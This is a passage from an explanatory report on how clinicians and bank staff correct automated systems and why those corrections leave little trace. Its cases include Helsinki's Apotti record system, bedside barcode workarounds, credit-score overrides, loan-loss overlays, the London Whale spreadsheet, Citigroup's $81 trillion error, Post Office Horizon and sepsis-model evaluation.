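*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 American studies of drafted replies and reported low adoption in real-world pilots and a near-universal need for edits before sending. The same research group wrote both reviews, and they cover some of the same pilots, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. Still, clinicians in several studies wanted to keep the tool. In one pilot they reported less exhaustion even though their reply times hadn't changed, perhaps because correcting a draft feels easier than writing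 a reply from scratch.

### When the record system itself needs repair

In the cases so far, a clinician corrects a particular output, but doctors in Helsinki described a record system that they had to correct all day. The system, Apotti, is a patient data platform for hospitals, health stations and social services in southern Finland. A publicly owned company adapted it from software by Epic, the American firm that also supplies the record systems in Irvine and Groningen. The first hospital began using it in November 2018. In a 2021 survey of doctors in the region, fewer than 10% agreed that information systems help improve the quality of care, compared with 44% before Apotti.

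Ruckenstein's *The Darker Qualities of Repair* reports on four workshops with 25 doctors in March 2023. She argues that research on repair tends to emphasise learning and renewal, and she looks instead at three forms of repair that don't improve anything.

Corrective clicks are the clicks doctors make to piece together a patient's situation from fragments. One doctor described the record as a long list of small entries that look alike, where a nappy change may appear beside a cardiologist's instructions. The doctor has to open the entries one at a time to find the one that matters. Others described sore wrists, and one said that after clicking through so many places they would forget what they were looking for. These clicks correct the doctor's incomplete picture of the patient without changing any data.

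Workflow fixes adapt the system to the way a department works. One doctor who also served as Apotti support hid unused parts of the screen for colleagues, because the department used only four of the twenty visible tabs. Another rebuilt the pages for each new employee, and the group hoped that the next update would not delete the changes. Doctors also wrote text in Word and pasted it in, or created shortcuts that insert standard phrases. Because doctors move between units, a screen that suits one job may be wrong for the next, and someone has to set it up again.

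Cosmetic repair changes the system but leaves the underlying problem in place. One doctor compared it to painting over mould. Doctors can report problems to IT support by writing a "ticket". Another doctor said that support could take a year to reply and then ask about things the ticket had already explained. Another had made a set of proposals two years earlier, and one had finally succeeded. The system now fills in the location code on death certificates, which has about 15 digits and is always the same in that department. This is useful but doesn't make the patient record any easier to read. A doctor who had written dozens of tickets said that support often replied "We can't fix this", because the feature belonged to Epic's software and the Finnish company had no right to change it.

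The doctors at these workshops were not typical users of Apotti. They had answered an open invitation from a medical society. Of the 24 whose background answers were not lost in a technical glitch, 18 viewed the system negatively, five were neutral and one was positive. Ruckenstein tried to recruit doctors who had publicly praised it. Many promised to come but did not, and one explained afterwards that people with positive views were tired of being hectored about its faults.

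Several participants had worked in Apotti support or had advanced degrees in computer science, so they may also have been more able to build fixes than their colleagues. The workshops are good evidence that doctors make these kinds of repairs and of how they do it, but not of how common the repairs are or how much time and effort they take. Some doctors thought they now saw seven patients a day instead of nine, but had no official data to support this. They also suspected that the system had compromised patient safety, which the workshops could not test either.

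### An older example: barcodes at the bedside

Clinicians worked around safety software long before language models arrived. Many hospitals use barcodes to prevent medication errors. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug, and the software checks that the patient, drug, dose and time match the order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied how nurses at five hospitals used these systems by shadowing them, interviewing staff and analysing the logs.

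Researchers found 15 types of workaround to barcode scanning and 31 types of cause. The causes included wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, smudged or torn drug labels, dead batteries and dropped wireless connections. Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorjambs or their own belt rings, and scanned those instead.

If a wristband won't scan and a patient needs medicine, scanning a copy of its barcode gets the medicine delivered. But the software then confirms only that the drug matches the name on the copy, and nothing confirms that this person is in the bed. The Helsinki doctors' fixes mostly took up their own time and attention, whereas scanning a barcode on a doorjamb removes a check that would have protected the patient from a mix-up.

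### Which corrections the record system keeps

The software in all of these settings stores a lot of information. The table compares what it probably records about each correction with what a later reader would still need to find out.

| Correction | What the system holds | What a later reader would have to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Duke doctor rejects an alert | The patient's move to the Screened page | What did the nurse find in the chart, and why did the doctor say no? |
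| An Irvine clinician edits a draft note | Both versions, if the hospital keeps the draft | Was the draft wrong, or did the clinician prefer other words? |
| A Groningen clinician discards a draft reply | The button pressed, the times and both texts | What was wrong with the draft? |
| A Helsinki doctor clicks through fragments | Probably a log of the entries opened | What was the doctor looking for? |
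| A Helsinki doctor hides unused tabs | The new layout, until an update removes it | What problem did the old layout cause? |
| A Helsinki doctor writes a ticket | A description of the problem | Did anyone act on it? |
| A nurse overrides a barcode alert | An entry in the override log | Was the alert wrong? |
| A nurse scans a copied barcode | An ordinary successful scan | Where was the patient? |

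The systems work best where their designers expected people to disagree with the output. Duke's app had a page for rejected alerts but no place for the nurses' chart reviews, which nobody had planned. The reply software in Groningen had a button for starting without the draft. At Irvine and Groningen, researchers could study the edits only because both the draft and the edited text still existed. If a hospital keeps only the final note, a reader can't tell whether the software or the doctor supplied the dose in "Keppra 500 mg BID".

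Only the Helsinki tickets reliably include a reason, in the doctor's own words. But a ticket is a request for a repair, and the doctor has to keep clicking until it is made. Some doctors had stopped writing tickets because they had heard the backlog was already too long.

The barcode logs could mislead a manager who relied on them. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications, and those overrides were visible in the logs. But when a nurse scanned a copy of the patient's barcode from a doorjamb, the software detected no mismatch, and the log looked the same as if the nurse had scanned the patient's wristband. The researchers could tell the difference because they were watching from the corridor.

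## What do staff in banks and other financial operations correct, and how?

Staff in banks and other financial firms override credit scores, adjust the output of loss-prediction models, copy figures by hand between systems that don't connect, and change ledger entries that software got wrong. Firms can test some of these corrections against later results, because borrowers eventually repay or default and two ledgers either agree or differ. The researchers who studied edited clinical notes could not test the edits this way.

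### Overriding a credit score

A bank that scores loan applicants sets a cut-off, but its staff can override the result. A low-side override approves someone who scored below the cut-off, as Ruth O'Dowd's analyst did. A high-side override refuses someone who scored above it, perhaps because the analyst knows the applicant's employer is about to close. The analyst usually has to give a reason, and a senior colleague may have to agree if the loan is large.

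The bank learns much more from low-side overrides. If O'Dowd keeps up her instalments, the analyst was probably right about her. But if an analyst refuses someone with a good score, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. Comparing overridden loans with the rest also reveals little about whether discretion improves lending, because analysts choose which scores to override. Finding out requires giving discretion to some lenders at random and withholding it from others.

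Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later. Such companies are lenders, although they charge no interest and decide only how much each customer may owe. They averaged more than 7,000 customers each, so they bought credit scores from a firm called Credit2B. Its neural network used payment records, financial statements and other data to estimate whether a customer would pay on time. The software turned that estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and then into a recommended credit line, the most the customer should owe.

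Before the experiment, the recommendation appeared on screen as a single number that the lender could not change. Many lenders had to attach the Credit2B report to their paperwork when they approved a sale on credit. Some employers made them follow it strictly, while others allowed small deviations or required a manager's approval. In a survey that 14% of lenders answered, one wrote that the scores were excellent for well-established companies but fell short for certain others.

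The experiment ran as follows.

1. The researchers assigned about half of the companies at random to a treatment group. None of the companies knew that they were in an experiment.
2. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave the treatment group a slider, with the model's credit line in the middle, "Conservative" at the left end and "Aggressive" at the right. An email and an online seminar told these lenders to use it if they had private information about a customer.
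3. A lender who moved the slider changed the credit line on the report itself. The paperwork therefore still matched the amount lent, and the lender didn't have to depart from the approval procedure.
4. The researchers compared how lending and payments changed in the two groups up to February 2019.

They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the treatment group. If late payments fell by five points among lenders with the slider and by two points among the others, the slider's estimated effect would be a three-point fall. The subtraction removes changes common to both groups, such as slow payment around Christmas.

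| Outcome | Lenders with the slider, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Gap between the amount lent and the model's recommendation | 18% larger increase |
| Total credit supplied | No detectable difference |
| Payment defaults | 13% larger reduction |
| Average credit score of customers, from another firm's model | 2 to 3 points more improvement |
| Sales orders | 68% larger increase |

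The lenders moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and much of the extra credit went to customers with lower scores. Their customers' payments still improved. "Default" here is a mild measure that includes any balance that was current one month and up to 30 days late the next. But the probability that a debt would go to a collection agency also fell more for the lenders with the slider.

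The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The lenders had information about these customers that was unavailable to the model. For example, one lender recorded that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous with credit from the start. For listed companies, and for private ones with a social media account, lenders with the slider did no better than the control group.

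Lenders did worse with customers who bought from many competing suppliers. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders accepted more risk with these customers to win sales, which would fit the rise in orders. If so, the lenders weren't correcting the model's estimate of risk. The model predicted late payment, but lenders also cared about revenue, so a deviation from the model can reflect either a different goal or a mistake.

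The experiment measured only two months of payments after the first adjustments. The treatment group received both the slider and encouragement to use its private information, so the encouragement may have caused part of the effect. The researchers did not preregister their comparisons between types of customer, although they checked them with a separate machine-learning search for subgroups. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a bank's own override statistics.

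Credit2B's system did not save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lenders lent. A manager who opened a credit report afterwards would have seen only the new figure.

Findings differ on how much people add. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in car lending, in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on risky, complicated ones. The gap was also wider at thresholds where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. This result and that of Costello and colleagues can both be right, because this experiment compared a machine with a human process, whereas theirs compared a machine with a machine plus some human discretion.

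In a study of small-business loans, *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that loan officers added more profit to an AI model's recommendations when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a database, such as the reason for a lawsuit. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically.

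### Adjusting what a loss model predicts

Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for financial instruments, a bank must estimate how much it will lose on its loans and set aside money, called a provision, before borrowers default. In the simplest version, a model estimates the loss on each group of loans by multiplying the amount owed, the probability of default and the share of the debt that the bank would lose in a default.

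When staff think the model's output leaves something out, they can use expert judgement to change it. This is called a post-model adjustment, or overlay. Suppose a bank has lent £200 million to restaurants. Its model puts the probability of default at 2% and the loss in a default at 40%, which gives a provision of £1.6 million. Then energy prices double. The model has no input for energy prices and was trained on data from years when energy was cheap. Credit staff review the restaurants' accounts, decide that those owing £60 million have margins too thin to cope, and raise that group's probability of default to 5%.

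| Group | Amount owed | Probability of default | Loss in a default | Provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All restaurants, model alone | £200m | 2% | 40% | £1.60m |
| Thin margins, after the adjustment | £60m | 5% | 40% | £1.20m |
| Other restaurants | £140m | 2% | 40% | £1.12m |
| Total after the adjustment | £200m | | | £2.32m |

The adjustment raises the model's original figure of £1.6 million by £720,000, or 45%. If the bank then loses £2.3 million, its provisions will look accurate, although the model alone would have underestimated the loss by £700,000.

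Banks had to use expert judgement to correct their models' default forecasts on a large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic. The models were based on earlier recessions, in which defaults rose when unemployment rose and output fell. But in 2020 governments paid wages and lenders granted payment holidays, so many people who would otherwise have defaulted did not. Nobody had data from a comparable event with which to build a better model, so judgement was the quickest remedy available.

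This kind of adjustment usually leaves a much better record than a clerk's correction. Credit staff propose it, a committee discusses it, and auditors examine it if it is large enough to matter. Big banks often disclose the main adjustments in their annual reports, so a reader can separate the model's estimate from the human addition, which is impossible with O'Dowd's salary field.

In *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the European Central Bank examined how banks provide for risks that their historical data hardly cover, such as energy shocks and climate change. It objected to "umbrella" overlays, which cover several risks with one sum and don't show how much each contributes. In the restaurant example, the bank could add £720,000 to the total. The provision would be the same, but nobody could tell which restaurants had prompted it, and an employee reviewing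 one of their loans would still see a 2% chance of default.

An adjustment can also stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the bank's developers add energy prices to the model the following year, and the model alone now produces a provision of £2.2 million. If nobody removes the old adjustment, the provision becomes £2.92 million, and the bank has counted the same risk twice. Managers can also use adjustments to smooth their results, because a large provision lowers this year's profit and releasing it raises a later year's. From outside, this may look much like an honest correction of a weak model.

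### Copying figures between spreadsheets

Staff also do repair work when they have to supply a model with its data because nobody has connected the systems that hold them. The best-known example comes from JPMorgan Chase, which lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called the trader behind the largest positions the London Whale.

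The bank's Chief Investment Office measured this portfolio's risk by value at risk (VaR). A VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means that the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on about one day in twenty. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), the office exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row in January 2012. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which appeared to immediately halve VaR. The bank later discovered that the new model had not been properly implemented and went back to the old one.

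JPMorgan published an internal task force's report on the losses in January 2013. R-bloggers' *Did an Excel error bring down the London Whale?* quotes its description of the new model, which ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets that had to be completed by hand, by copying and pasting data from one to the next. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) reports that the bank's own model reviewers had noted that this manual process was "error prone" and "not easily scalable". The task force's report recorded that the process should be automated, but nobody automated it.

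The Senate subcommittee that later investigated wrote, in a passage quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, that the model's developer also operated it, at the portfolio manager's request. The model needed manual uploads of important trading data every day. The person best placed to notice an error was therefore checking his own model while working for the part of the bank whose risk it measured.

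One of the errors was in the formula for how much a rate had changed. The spreadsheet was supposed to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the result by their average. According to the task force, it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 4 to 5, the correct calculation would be 1 divided by 4.5, or about 22%, but the spreadsheet would give 1 divided by 9, or about 11%. Two numbers' sum is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change. Smaller changes made the portfolio look less volatile and lowered the VaR.

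Copying and pasting gives a person some chance to notice a strange figure, as O'Dowd's intake clerk did. But someone who checks that the right prices are in the right cells is not checking the formula that uses them. Automating the transfer would have removed copying mistakes but not this error, because the formula would still have produced wrong results from correct data every day.

The error was also welcome, because halving the VaR brought the office back within its limit. The office had as little reason to query the figure as O'Dowd would have had to query an inflated salary. If the VaR had doubled instead, putting the office further over its limit, people would probably have looked for a mistake.

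The spreadsheet was only one cause of the trading losses. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank put only part of the blame on it, and traders had built up the positions for other reasons. In the *Form 8-K* (2013) that announced the report, JPMorgan Chase warned that regulators and others might see the facts differently. The wrong VaR mattered because it hid part of the risk while there was still time to reduce it.

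### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The sum was more than thirty times the bank's total assets. Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that relied on an internal account of the event and two people familiar with it.

The Financial Times reported that a sanctions check had stopped the customer's payments, and that they remained stuck in the system after staff cleared them. As a workaround, the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with fifteen zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

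A second official, who had to check the entry before the bank processed it the next day, also missed the error. An hour and a half after the payment posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the payment several hours later. According to CNBC's *Another ‘near miss’*, Citigroup reported the event to two of its regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Quartz explains that a "near miss" occurs when a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money.

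The third employee caught the error by looking at the bank's balances, where an extra $81 trillion is hard to overlook. The first two people had looked at the payment itself, which was entered on a screen that neither may have known well. Checking the balances would be much less likely to catch a small error. If the person entering the payment had left one zero too many and credited $2,800, the total would hardly have changed, and the bank might have learned of the mistake only by comparing the entry with the original payment order, or from a customer who reported it.

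According to Entrepreneur's *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*, the bank called the mistake an inputting error and said that so large a payment would not have gone through anyway. That is plausible, since no bank could send $81 trillion. If so, the third employee was not the last barrier before a loss. But the employee still corrected the customer's account, and a limit that blocks impossible payments would not stop a wrong payment of an ordinary size.

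The press could describe this correction in detail because the amount was absurd and someone leaked an account of it. The Financial Times also reported ten near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024, down from thirteen the year before. That count excludes any smaller payments that staff corrected.

### What supervisors ask of banks

Banking supervisors have written rules and guidance for several of these corrections. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (BCBS 239) in January 2013, the same month as JPMorgan's report. The principles cover how large banks collect figures from their many systems and combine them into risk reports.

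BCBS 239 allows human intervention where professional judgement requires it, and spreadsheets if banks control them properly. But it asks a bank to document each manual workaround, explaining why it is appropriate, how much the accuracy of the bank's risk data depends on it, and what the bank will do to reduce the workaround's impact. A bank that followed this advice would have had to record that its VaR depended on one person's copying and pasting. Compliance has been slow, and in November 2023 the Committee reported that only two of 31 large banks fully complied with all the principles.

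The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has rules for changes to a model's output. They are in SS1/23, a statement of model-risk principles that took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. SS1/23 uses "post-model adjustment" broadly, for management overlays, overrides of a model and other changes to its output where the model misses a risk.

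Under SS1/23, a bank should use a consistent process for such adjustments across the firm. Staff should document why they made an adjustment and how they calculated it. People who did not make it should review it, more closely for larger amounts, and the bank should plan how to deal with the weakness in the model. For the restaurant loans, this would mean recording why £60 million of debt looked risky, having someone else test the 5% figure, and deciding when to add energy prices to the model.

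For fifteen years, the main US guidance was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 and the OCC issued too. Banks were supposed to examine the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. The letter described frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, as a sign that the model might need to be rebuilt. Following this guidance in the slider experiment would have required Credit2B's customers to keep the adjustments that its platform discarded.

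On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. In that letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC describes the new approach as risk-based, so a bank should put more effort into the models that could do more harm.

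The agencies have also made the guidance less binding in practice. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." According to the consultancy KPMG, supervisors will still criticise a bank if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, but not merely for departing from the guidance. A bank therefore has less reason to fear criticism if it stops tracking its overrides, unless doing so leads to one of these problems.

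According to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the new guidance also excludes AI agents and generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content, but applies to other AI models. If O'Dowd's bank were a large American one, the guidance would cover the statistical model that scored her but not a language model that read her payslip, even though the misread payslip could lead to the same refusal. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

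All of these documents cover models and their input and output data. They barely cover corrections like that of the second clerk at O'Dowd's bank, who retyped a surname in a search box. That isn't an overlay, and it probably wouldn't appear in a register of manual workarounds.

### Horizon: corrections that the branch could not see

Self-employed sub-postmasters, who run many of the British Post Office's branches, had to pay for errors in their accounts but could not see all the corrections. From 1999 they had to keep these accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied and maintained. At the end of each accounting period, they counted their cash and stock and compared them with Horizon's figure. The Post Office demanded that they make good any shortfall, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

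The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. To show that a shortfall had another cause, they needed to find out where it came from. They could print reports of recent transactions but had no direct access to the full audit data or to Fujitsu's records of known software errors. After the Post Office removed an account in which branches could hold disputed sums, Horizon also had no button for disputing a shortfall. Sub-postmasters could pay it, agree to settle it later or call a helpline.

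Some corrections did appear on sub-postmasters' screens. When the Post Office's central staff found a mismatch, for example between a branch's figures and a bank's, they could send the branch a transaction correction, which the sub-postmaster had to accept before it changed the accounts. Sub-postmasters might disagree with a correction or not understand it, but they knew it existed.

In the group action that Alan Bates and other sub-postmasters brought against the Post Office, Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that Fujitsu's support staff could also insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, they could make an inserted transaction look as if it came from the branch's own counter. The Post Office had denied for years that anyone could alter branch accounts in this way.

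Support staff had legitimate reasons to repair data, such as a software error that left a branch with an entry that made no sense. But a wrong or incomplete repair could create a new discrepancy at the branch. The sub-postmaster would then search the branch's records for a mistake that nobody there had made.

One error from 2010 shows how the two companies thought about such repairs. When a sub-postmaster cancelled a certain step at the end of an accounting period, Horizon could show the branch as balanced while the central records still held a gain or loss. The error affected about sixty branches. Notes from a meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff, which later became evidence, list three possible solutions:

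1. Change the figures in the branch's system so that the discrepancy appeared there. The notes warned that this could lead to questions about tampering.
2. Correct the central accounts and recover the money from the branch, or refund it, through the normal process.
3. Write off the loss.

The staff preferred the second solution. The notes also recorded a concern that telling branches about the error could damage confidence in Horizon. Correcting the central records was reasonable accounting, because it would make the two ledgers agree. But a sub-postmaster who received a demand without an explanation could not tell it from a demand for a genuine shortfall. Other sub-postmasters, whom the Post Office was then accusing, also had no way of learning that Horizon had shown false balances elsewhere.

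Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that software errors had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. A public inquiry under the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams has since taken evidence from sub-postmasters, engineers and executives. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to victims and their compensation. According to this volume, roughly 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon evidence, and at least thirteen people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

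Williams also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained, for as long as that version was in use, that the system's data were always accurate. Meanwhile, Fujitsu's engineers were repairing the effects of errors and recording the errors in logs that the sub-postmasters could not read.

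## Why do the corrections leave so little trace?

A trace is a record that would later show someone else that a person made a correction, who made it and why. Ruth O'Dowd's loan needed five corrections. Nobody hid any of them, but her file probably holds a proper trace of only one, the analyst's override, because the bank expected analysts to disagree with the score and gave them a menu for doing so.

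### The software keeps the final value

Most business software is built to store the current facts of a case, such as a salary, an address or an amount owed. When the intake clerk typed £2,140 over £240, the new figure replaced the old one. The clerk made the change because no full-time nurse earns £240 a month, but didn't record that reason. A database can keep both the old figure and the reason for a change, but somebody has to ask for the extra fields, and the bank doesn't need them to process a loan.

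The bank's staff figures have the same gap. If one clerk corrects thirty salaries in a day and another lets every misreading through, a report of applications processed per hour will show only that the careless clerk was faster. In *From Bedside to Bytes*, a short review of digital technology in healthcare work, Kyratsis (2026) argues that documentation defines which work counts as legitimate, so work that nobody turns into data becomes invisible. The review offers a framework and doesn't measure how much work disappears this way.

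### Each correction is too small to report

Hospitals have formal incident reporting systems for recording problems. For *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 people, mostly doctors and nurses, at a teaching hospital in Ontario. The hospital asked staff to file a report whenever care harmed a patient or could have done so. But when staff could fix a problem themselves, they usually did so without reporting it.

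One nurse described picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, noticing and putting it back. Someone had told her that this was a near miss and needed a report, but she said "we would drown in paperwork". When a doctor wrote an order in the wrong patient's chart, nurses phoned and asked the doctor to write it in the right one. Another patient received short-acting insulin instead of long-acting. The team noticed early and checked the patient's blood sugar, and a junior doctor saw no need for a report.

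The nurse had a point about paperwork. The clerk who searched for ODOWD needed twenty seconds to retype the name. If a report took five minutes, recording the correction would take fifteen times as long as making it.

Staff also get used to problems that happen often. Requests for scans regularly went missing at the Ontario hospital, so staff carried them to radiology by hand, and nobody reported the losses. *Translating concerns into action*, a study of medical wards, found that staff no longer considered commonplace problems abnormal. Reports took so long to process that managers prioritised those describing harm, and little was done about the rest.

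Staff who expect no response have little reason to report problems. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 people who had filed reports described shortcomings in how their organisation handled those reports. Their most common complaint was that reports rarely led to concrete changes. Another was that they got no feedback, like the Helsinki doctors whose tickets went unanswered. Because all 52 had a complaint, the counts don't show how many staff feel this way.

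Small corrections could still add up to a visible total if one person saw them all. O'Dowd's application took about fifteen minutes of correcting, spread over five teams. If 200 applications a week needed as much, corrections would take 50 hours a week, more than a full-time job, but each team would see only about ten of those hours. To find the total, somebody would have to combine records from the document reader, the credit bureau search, the scoring software, the website and the ledger. These systems may identify the same customer by different numbers, and at least one of them doesn't handle O'Dowd's name correctly.

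### People fix the case and move on

The best-known study of what workers do after a quick fix comes from nursing. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours, then interviewed twelve nurses. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing.

The observers recorded 194 failures, or about one every hour and a quarter. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning that somebody did a task wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were what Tucker and Edmondson call problems, in which something, such as a missing medicine or broken equipment, stopped a nurse from doing a task. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did what was needed to continue the patient's care, told nobody and did not look into the cause. Only 7% of responses alerted anyone to the problem, even counting those where the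 nurse just mentioned it to a manager or the responsible department.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, along with several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds within minutes, but the other unit now had less linen than planned. Anyone who later looked at the stock figures might have found a shortage on that unit instead of hers.

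An inexperienced intensive care nurse moved a sleeping two-year-old to another ward and left him in his specialised bed, which should have gone back. The ward's nurse returned the bed and, in a rare exception, also phoned the intensive care manager so that the manager could explain the rule to the new nurse. She began the call by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

Tucker and Edmondson don't blame laziness or incompetence. Nine out of ten nurses whom they watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. The quick fix made sense to an individual nurse for several reasons:

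- Time spent on a report was time away from a patient who needed care now, while the benefit would go mostly to other nurses on later shifts.
- About 91% of the problems arose when information or material failed to reach the nurse properly, often from another department. She could borrow linen, but she couldn't reorganise the supply department.
- Asking for help could look like incompetence. Seventy percent of the nurses interviewed believed that their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone.
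- Solving the problem felt good. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed it said they were gratified when they found a way round an obstacle.

Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have removed, but managers received no record of that lost time. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at fixing these failures, so managers of a ward with good staff could have the least reason to suspect a fault.

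A third of the observation time was spent at one small hospital, and most of the failures had nothing to do with software. Nobody appears to have repeated the study in a loan office, so the 93% figure may not apply there. But the incentives are similar, because the clerk who retypes a surname also has a customer waiting and no control over the matching software.

### The software gets the credit

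Suppose O'Dowd's bank has an auditor check its document reader by comparing the salaries in 1,000 finished loan files with the payslips. The software misread 40 of them, and the intake clerk corrected 36. The auditor finds four wrong salaries and reports an accuracy of 99.6%. The software's own accuracy was 96%, but the auditor could have measured that only by checking the salaries before the clerk corrected them.

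In hospitals, a prediction model can also get credit for a doctor's judgement because that judgement is among its inputs. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted, used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal definition, and that order can raise the patient's risk score. If the patient then meets the definition, the high score counts as a successful prediction in an ordinary evaluation.

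Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that a clinician had recognised possible sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

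They then tested the model three times, excluding more of its later predictions each time. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictions included in the test | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
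| Only those before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the definition and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than chance. Part of the fall in performance may have come from having less data early in a stay, rather than from losing the clinicians' judgement.

Epic's revised model, released in 2022, depends much less on what clinicians have already noticed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the definition of sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed signs of recognising it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* likewise found little or no fall in AUROC when it excluded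 predictions made after orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, though under one definition the AUROC was only 0.75 before the first lactate order. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but in August 2025 Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

### A true alarm that counts as false

Human action can also make a good model look bad. In a hypothetical case, a model flags a patient with pneumonia as likely to develop organ failure. A doctor examines him and gives him antibiotics and fluids, and he goes home four days later. When the hospital evaluates the model by comparing alerts with outcomes, it scores this alert as false because the patient had no organ failure, even though the treatment may have prevented it. The hospital would score the alert the same way if he had never been in danger.

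Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments "confounding medical interventions". The example below shows their effect on 1,000 patients, of whom the model flags 200. Without the alerts, 100 patients would deteriorate. With the alerts, doctors prevent this in 50 of the flagged patients.

| | Without the alerts | After doctors act on the alerts |
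| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value (share of alerts that come true) | 40% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients who had an alert) | 80% | 60% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, but it looks worse in the second because doctors used it well. If they had saved all 80 flagged patients, both of its scores would be zero.

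Ansari and colleagues derive formulas that undo the distortion. To recover the original positive predictive value, the evaluator divides the model's effect on the overall rate of harm by the share of patients flagged, then subtracts the result from the observed value. Here the model lowered the rate of harm from 10% to 5%, an effect of −0.05, and flagged 20% of patients, so the original value is 0.15 − (−0.05 ÷ 0.20) = 0.40.

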